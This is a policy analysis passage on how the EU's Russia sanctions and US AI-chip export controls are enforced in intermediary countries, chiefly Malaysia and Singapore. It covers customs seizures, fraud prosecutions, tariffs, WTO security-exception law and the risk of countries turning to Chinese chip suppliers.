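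The European Court of Auditors' *EU trade sanctions against the Russian Federation* (2026) found that the EU had largely stopped direct exports of the goods Russia's military needs most, but that circumvention continued. The Brussels Times' *Too late, too narrow* (2026) reports from the same audit that total EU trade with Russia fell 77 per cent, from €253 billion in 2021 to €58 billion in 2025. These totals include imports from Russia and are a poor measure of what Russia obtained elsewhere. EU parts still turn up in recently made Russian missiles and drones.

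The auditors described two ways around the rules. Some exporters choose a member state with weaker customs checks. The Baltic countries, for instance, ask for more documents than Italy or Bulgaria. Others supply Russia from a subsidiary's factory outside the EU. According to the Kyiv School of Economics, subsidiaries of Western companies made 44 per cent of the goods exported to Russia from countries that have not imposed sanctions. The United States is better placed to prevent both, because it has a single licensing agency and its foreign direct product rule covers many chips made abroad.

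Whistleblower reports have not helped much. The Commission received 2,600 and passed on only about 260 to national authorities or the EU's diplomatic service. Paying people to report chip smuggling would be similarly wasteful if BIS lacked the staff to follow up.

It is too early to judge the ban on sales to Kyrgyzstan. Ukraine's presidential envoy on sanctions says the mechanism "is working" and wants the EU to use it more widely, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine urges EU to stop re-export schemes used to circumvent sanctions*. But Ukraine has an obvious interest in that. A better test will be whether sales of machining centres to Kazakhstan or Uzbekistan now rise.

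### Why chips are easier to follow and harder to deny

Many companies make capacitors and ball bearings, and dealers around the world keep them in stock. A drone factory's supply could fit in a few vans. But only a handful of companies design advanced AI chips, and a server that contains eight of them costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. The server's manufacturer can record the serial numbers and ask to inspect the machine later. Running thousands of these servers also requires a building with a very large power supply, which is hard to hide.

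Russia could replace many European goods with Chinese ones. China has its own AI chips, but the foreign direct product rule keeps other foreign suppliers from freely selling it chips as good as Nvidia's best. Smuggling and renting therefore matter more to China's supply than re-exports from three neighbours did to Russia's. Stopping smuggling and renting would achieve more, but Chinese buyers have more reason to keep trying to get the chips, and their economy is many times the size of Russia's.

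A whole-country ban would also cost chip exporters much more. European sales to Central Asia and the Caucasus are a "rounding error" for German and Italian exporters, according to Brookings' *Transshipments from the EU to Russia*, but Malaysia is a major market for AI chips. Most of the demand there may be legitimate, so licences suit that trade better than a ban like Article 12f.

The European precedent helps least with remote use. If a machining centre in Bishkek makes a part for a Russian missile, customs officers can look for the part when it crosses a border, but a model trained on rented chips never passes through customs. The EU restricts some services to Russian organisations, and added outsourced cybersecurity in April 2026, but these rules mainly bind European providers. They would not stop a Malaysian company from renting out European machines.

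### Whether raising costs is enough

Critics of the sanctions can point to the European parts in new Russian missiles and argue that the rules have only made the war more expensive for Russia. Supporters reply that this was the purpose, because Russia has a limited budget and cannot spend the money it pays middlemen on more missiles. They do not see continued re-exports as proof of failure, because each one costs Russia more than the direct purchase it replaced.

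The European Court of Auditors supports part of this reply, since it found that dual-use imports from outside the EU now cost Russia more. But the account in The Brussels Times gives no figure for the increase, and the auditors say the Commission has no clearly defined criteria for judging the sanctions' economic effects. The official aims also go beyond raising costs and include restricting Russia's access to the items it uses in the war and weakening its industry in the medium term. Higher prices serve those aims only if Russia ends up with fewer weapons.

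Whether raising the price of restricted parts reduces the number of weapons Russia can buy depends partly on how much of a weapon's cost comes from those parts. Suppose a drone costs $50,000, including $1,000 of imported electronics. If the price of the electronics doubles, the drone costs $51,000, and a $10 million budget buys 196 drones instead of 200. For cheap components, the critics are therefore mostly right, and the rules need to cause shortages or delays to have much effect.

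An AI server is different, because accelerators made up 77 per cent of its cost in the earlier example. If their price doubles, the same $10 million buys 21 servers instead of 38. The argument that raising costs is itself a success is therefore much stronger for chips than for the goods the EU is trying to keep from Russia. It is weaker for rented computing, because a Chinese company that rents from a lawful data centre in Malaysia pays no smuggler's markup.

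## Getting the intermediary country to enforce

A country can collect an import duty at its own ports, but it needs help abroad to enforce an export control. Once a server lands in Kuala Lumpur, only Malaysian customs officers can search the warehouse, open the crate, or detain the shipment. They can also act earlier than most American prosecutors, by stopping a server in transit before it reaches the buyer.

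### Malaysia's permit rule and airport seizures

In March 2025, Malaysia's then trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said the United States wanted his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune. Four months later, Malaysia began requiring a permit under its Strategic Trade Act for high-performance AI chips of American origin. Companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping such chips out of the country.

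The rule covers transit and transshipment as well as ordinary exports. A server can sit in an airport's free-trade zone and be flown out again without legally entering the Malaysian market, so a rule limited to exports might have missed it. Because even a truthfully described server now needs a permit, a smuggler has to apply for one or lie about the cargo, and a false declaration gives customs a simple reason to seize the shipment.

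On 5 June 2026 officers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport found 72 servers declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). They were worth 52.9 million ringgit, or about $13 million, and were bound for another Asian country. On 15 October officers found the 30 falsely declared servers mentioned earlier, worth about $12 million. The October servers were worth more than twice as much each, perhaps because they contained newer chips.

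Customs suspects the same syndicate in both cases. AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026) reports that officials have linked it to at least five cases, with seizures totaling more than 100 million ringgit. The June and October shipments add up to about 102 million, so the others were probably small. The October shipment had arrived from elsewhere in Asia, so American export records might not have included this part of its route.

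The two seizures are good evidence that Malaysia enforces its rule, but weak evidence that it stops most smuggling. Their combined value of about $25 million is less than 1 per cent of the $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records for the previous two years.

The rule also has gaps. Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips, and data centres don't have to disclose their end users (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Customs therefore has no licensing record of which chips should still be in the country. In November 2026 the trade ministry was asking customs whether chips brought into Malaysia had since left. A register of imported chips, with serial numbers and owners, would make this much easier to check.

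The government has been careful about accusing companies. On 18 November, Zafrul's successor, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Malaysia had received no evidence of data-centre tenants re-exporting chips in breach of American rules (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). He wanted to see shipping manifests first, saying, "We cannot simply accuse." A day later, a deputy minister told parliament that Malaysia would review chip shipments for illegal re-exports with help from customs (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

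### Singapore's fraud charges

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it does prosecute companies for lying to their suppliers, which is an offence under Singaporean law whatever the goods are.

The main case concerns three companies known as the Aperia Group. Prosecutors allege that between November 2023 and February 2025 the group's executives told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers they were buying. Chua (2026) reports in *Nvidia chips case* that the servers apparently went on to Malaysia. A separate defendant, Li Ming, allegedly told Supermicro that a company called Luxuriate Your Life would keep its servers and lease them out. Police have seized about S$1 million from bank accounts and blocked the sale of a bungalow worth S$55 million.

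On 13 November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, with 41 money-laundering offences. Two companies linked to Shi had allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026), five people and six companies now face charges. The courts have not yet ruled on the allegations.

The theory behind the charges against Shi lets prosecutors pursue a later buyer who never spoke to the American supplier. Police say Shi had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were benefits of Aperia's fraud. But someone earlier in the chain must still have lied, so the theory would not catch honest dealers who resell a server without asking who owns the final buyer, or an operator that truthfully says it will keep the servers and then rents them to a Chinese company.

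The Megaspeed investigation has gone less well. Singapore began it in February 2025 to find out whether servers shipped through the country to Malaysia had then gone elsewhere, contrary to the companies' declarations. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) reports limited cooperation from Supermicro and little help from the US Justice Department and the FBI despite repeated requests. In February 2026 the police concluded they had too little evidence to charge Alice Huang over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for providing inaccurate information and barred her from returning to Singapore.

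American officials may have been protecting their own case, since US prosecutors announced the arrest of a Supermicro co-founder a month later. But the US government cannot reasonably complain about weak enforcement abroad while withholding the records that foreign police need. Singapore's police learned that the US was interested in Megaspeed only when BIS inspectors visited the company in June 2025, four months after the local investigation began.

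On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. The next day Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the two governments were working out a way for "America \[to\] do its own enforcement" (*S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*, by the journalist Wong, 2026). Such an arrangement could give BIS better access without requiring Singapore to adopt American controls.

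### Data centres, investment and Chinese customers

Malaysia has much more to lose than airport handling fees. According to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026), it approved 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of all approved investment. Across all industries, the United States was the largest foreign investor, with about 60 billion ringgit, followed by China and Singapore with about 38 billion each.

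The industry also depends on Chinese customers, who account for about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, people in the business told Teoh. Even before the November rule came out, bankers said about half of the financing deals for new projects had stalled. A former project manager in Shanghai told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". The people giving these estimates may have their own interests, but they agree that the potential loss is large.

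Malaysia can therefore stop smuggled servers with fairly little harm to its own economy, but restricting Chinese companies' access to rented computing could leave many data centres without customers. So far it has cooperated more on smuggling, as one would expect. It seizes servers at the airport but does not make data centres disclose their users.

The government has nevertheless taken one step against rented computing. After the Entity List announcement, it told data-centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve the seven blacklisted companies. This helps BIS because the Entity List on its own mainly restricts supplies to a company, rather than its use of rented computing. But the instruction is much narrower than checking every operator's customers.

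Singapore, by contrast, mainly wants to protect its reputation as a place where companies can sign contracts and arrange payment without attracting suspicion. It also wants the chips for its own companies and government. In 2025 about 18 per cent of Nvidia's revenue came from customers billed in Singapore, but only 1 to 2 per cent came from chips shipped there, according to Fortune. Prosecuting false end-user statements therefore helps Singapore protect its reputation and its access to chips while losing little trade.

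Both governments also have to consider China. In November 2025 China's commerce ministry told Malaysia that it had "grave concerns" about parts of the trade agreement Malaysia had signed with the United States. Malaysia risks losing Chinese investment and trade if it enforces American restrictions too eagerly, but its data centres may lose access to Nvidia chips if it does too little.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December 2026 that Malaysia could accept a condition that chips American companies make in Malaysia go only to the United States, but not conditions that stopped Chinese or other companies from investing and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He was conflating chips made in Malaysia with the subject of the November rule, which is mainly chips entering Malaysia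 for use there. Still, his answer suggests that Malaysia will resist any demand to exclude Chinese companies. Five days later he called the chip restrictions "quite worrying", though under control for now, and two ministers were to assess their effects, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026).

### Threats, agreements and tariffs on other grounds

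In the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warns that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. The department may respond by imposing import restrictions or new licence requirements for chips, or by lowering a country's status in the American export-control system, which could also make other American technology harder to buy. It can also put the foreign companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them.

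The summary of the rule does not define tolerating evasion. Malaysia seizes smuggled servers but requires no import licence, so officials could find that it tolerates evasion or that it does not. The EU followed a fairer procedure with Kyrgyzstan, giving the government its preliminary findings and a chance to respond before banning sales there. BIS could similarly tell Malaysia which measures it expects, such as an import register or unannounced inspections, and by when.

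BIS can change export licences by itself, but import restrictions need another legal basis. Section 233 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports from a person who has violated a national-security export control. That might cover a company caught smuggling, but not all Malaysian goods. The Supreme Court has also ruled out tariffs under the emergency-powers law, although that law still allows a president to block imports. A threat to restrict imports from particular companies or to tighten chip licences is therefore more credible than a threat to impose a new tariff on a whole country.

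Trade agreements are a more cooperative form of pressure. Malaysia's reciprocal trade agreement with the United States, signed in October 2025, commits Malaysia to align with American export controls and keep its companies from undermining them. The agreement also provides for cooperation against duty evasion. A US–Indonesian joint statement from July 2025 lists export controls and duty evasion together. In both cases, the United States treats the two kinds of rerouting as related problems and asks the same government to help with both.

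The current value of Malaysia's commitment is uncertain. Malaysia made it partly to limit emergency tariffs that the US Supreme Court later struck down, and Anwar was still describing negotiations with Washington in December 2026. The commitment is much broader than Malaysia's permit rule. Full alignment could require Malaysia to act against rented computing, which its trade ministry was still asking American officials to explain in November, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

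On 25 November, nine days after BIS filed the chip rule, the USTR proposed tariffs on 14 economies, including four of the five countries in that rule. Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026) lists proposed rates of up to 18 per cent for Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand and 20 per cent for Singapore. Brazil faces a separate case. The USTR's stated reason is excess manufacturing capacity, and the list also includes Switzerland and Japan, so the overlap with the chip rule is not evidence of a coordinated penalty.

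| Measure | Stated ground | Formal link to chip diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for five countries | Risk of diversion | Yes |
| Threatened consequences | Tolerating evasion of the chip rule | Yes, but without a published test |
| Reciprocal trade agreements | Wider trade and security cooperation | Yes, where they contain an export-control commitment |
| November 2026 tariff proposals | Excess manufacturing capacity | None |

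Negotiations could still link the proposals to chips. Singapore's proposed rate would fall from 20 to 10 per cent if it concluded a reciprocal trade agreement, and the United States could ask for an export-control commitment like Malaysia's in return. According to Stevenson's *List of Countries Hit By New Trump Tariffs* (2026), the proposals should respect tariff limits in existing agreements.

Combining demands in this way can weaken a government's incentive to enforce. It may work harder against chip smuggling if it expects lower tariffs in return, but it has less reason to do so if new tariffs arrive anyway on unrelated grounds. Gundermann (2026) argues in *USTR's Overcapacity Findings* that the proposed tariffs will hinder American efforts to solve excess capacity itself. They could also make cooperation on chips harder.

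### American law on foreign soil

Many governments object to American rules that still apply to goods after they leave the United States. A country normally has authority over its territory and nationals, and a sale between two Malaysian companies in Kuala Lumpur involves no American territory or nationals.

This objection has succeeded before. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline if they used American technology or had American parent companies. The European Community replied that goods and technology have no nationality. A Dutch court ordered the local subsidiary of an American company to deliver its goods despite the ban, and the United States lifted the restrictions that November.

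American officials can answer that nobody has to buy American chips and that buyers know the conditions. They also don't need a Malaysian court if they can refuse the next shipment. This works well in practice, but it doesn't settle whether a foreign company that never dealt with an American seller has accepted those conditions. A Malaysian permit requirement avoids the problem because Malaysian officers then enforce Malaysian law. Local rules are therefore more valuable than one would guess from the modest seizures made under them.

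Another objection comes from world trade law. GATT generally forbids export restrictions other than duties and similar charges, and licences that officials may refuse can count as restrictions. It also requires a member to treat exports to all other members alike. Requiring licences for chips going to Malaysia but not to many other members is therefore hard to defend under the ordinary rules.

### The security exception

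The United States would reply with Article XXI, which permits action that a country "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action falls into one of several categories. The relevant categories are trade in goods that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment, and measures taken during a war or "other emergency in international relations". The United States maintains that each country decides for itself whether the exception applies.

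WTO panels have disagreed. The leading case, from 2019, concerns transit. Russia had required Ukrainian goods bound for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan to enter from Belarus under special seals. The panel held that it could decide for itself whether an emergency existed. If one did, a country could define its own security interests in good faith, but its measures had to be plausibly related to the emergency. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine was clearly an emergency and the border controls met that test.

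In 2022, panels ruled against the United States over its steel and aluminium tariffs, which it had defended partly by pointing to global excess capacity. They found that this was not the kind of emergency required. Another panel that year rejected the US rule that goods from Hong Kong carry a "China" label. It accepted that the United States had concerns about Hong Kong, but found that relations had not deteriorated enough to qualify.

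Chip controls have a better security argument than either measure. BIS can point to military uses of AI, and requiring a licence for chips is closely connected to keeping them from military users. But the military-supply category fits awkwardly if the buyer is a Malaysian cloud company serving online shops, and after the Hong Kong ruling a panel might not regard general tension with China as an emergency. A tariff on Malaysian furniture to punish lax chip enforcement would be even harder to justify. The capacity tariffs proposed in November would have little chance of being upheld under the steel panels' reasoning.

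A WTO ruling might not change much. The United States appealed the 2022 decisions to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear appeals since 2019, so the decisions are not binding. China's December 2022 WTO complaint about the original chip controls has produced no panel ruling. For Malaysia, the legal argument is mainly useful in negotiations.

### Whether pressure helps Chinese suppliers

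The policy objection is that countries under pressure will turn to China for chips and investment. Seer and Tseng, analysts at a Taiwanese government-funded think tank, make this argument in *Courting the “compute neutrals”*. They describe Malaysia as a "compute neutral" that wants business from both sides, and recommend a partnership with shared rules and a list of trusted operators. They warn that poorly designed enforcement could push such countries closer to China, though they do not oppose enforcement itself. Crochet and Zhou made a related objection to European duties, which they said deprived host countries of investment because of a trade dispute between others.

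Some evidence supports this concern. China and Malaysia signed several cooperation agreements in April 2025, while Washington was threatening high tariffs, and Anwar has refused to exclude Chinese companies. A Malaysian operator that must wait months for a licence also has a reason to consider Huawei's Ascend chips, especially if its customers are Chinese and already write software for those chips.

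In the most direct test so far, however, pressure produced more cooperation in the short term. In May 2025 the Malaysian government distanced itself from a plan to use Ascend chips in a national AI project. Seer and Tseng note that this followed new BIS guidance warning that using Ascend chips could itself breach American rules. Two months later Malaysia introduced its permit rule. But a government that retreats under threat does not necessarily prefer American technology, and the November 2026 licence requirement is a much greater burden than the earlier guidance.

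The supply of Chinese chips is another limit. Chinese companies are paying smugglers and foreign data centres for Nvidia hardware, which suggests Chinese manufacturers have few equally good chips to spare. If that changes, long waits for American licences will cost American suppliers much more.

Even then, a switch would not necessarily defeat the purpose of the controls. Suppose Huawei sends 10,000 accelerators to a Malaysian data centre that rents them to Chinese companies. Those companies have no more computing power than if the chips had stayed in China. Nvidia loses a sale, and Huawei gains foreign customers, money and experience, which could help it build better chips later. That is a serious long-term drawback, but renting 10,000 additional Nvidia chips would give the same companies more computing power immediately.

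BIS can reduce this risk by deciding quickly on applications from operators with good records and few Chinese customers. Slow licensing would give these operators, whom the United States has the least reason to restrict, the strongest incentive to look elsewhere.
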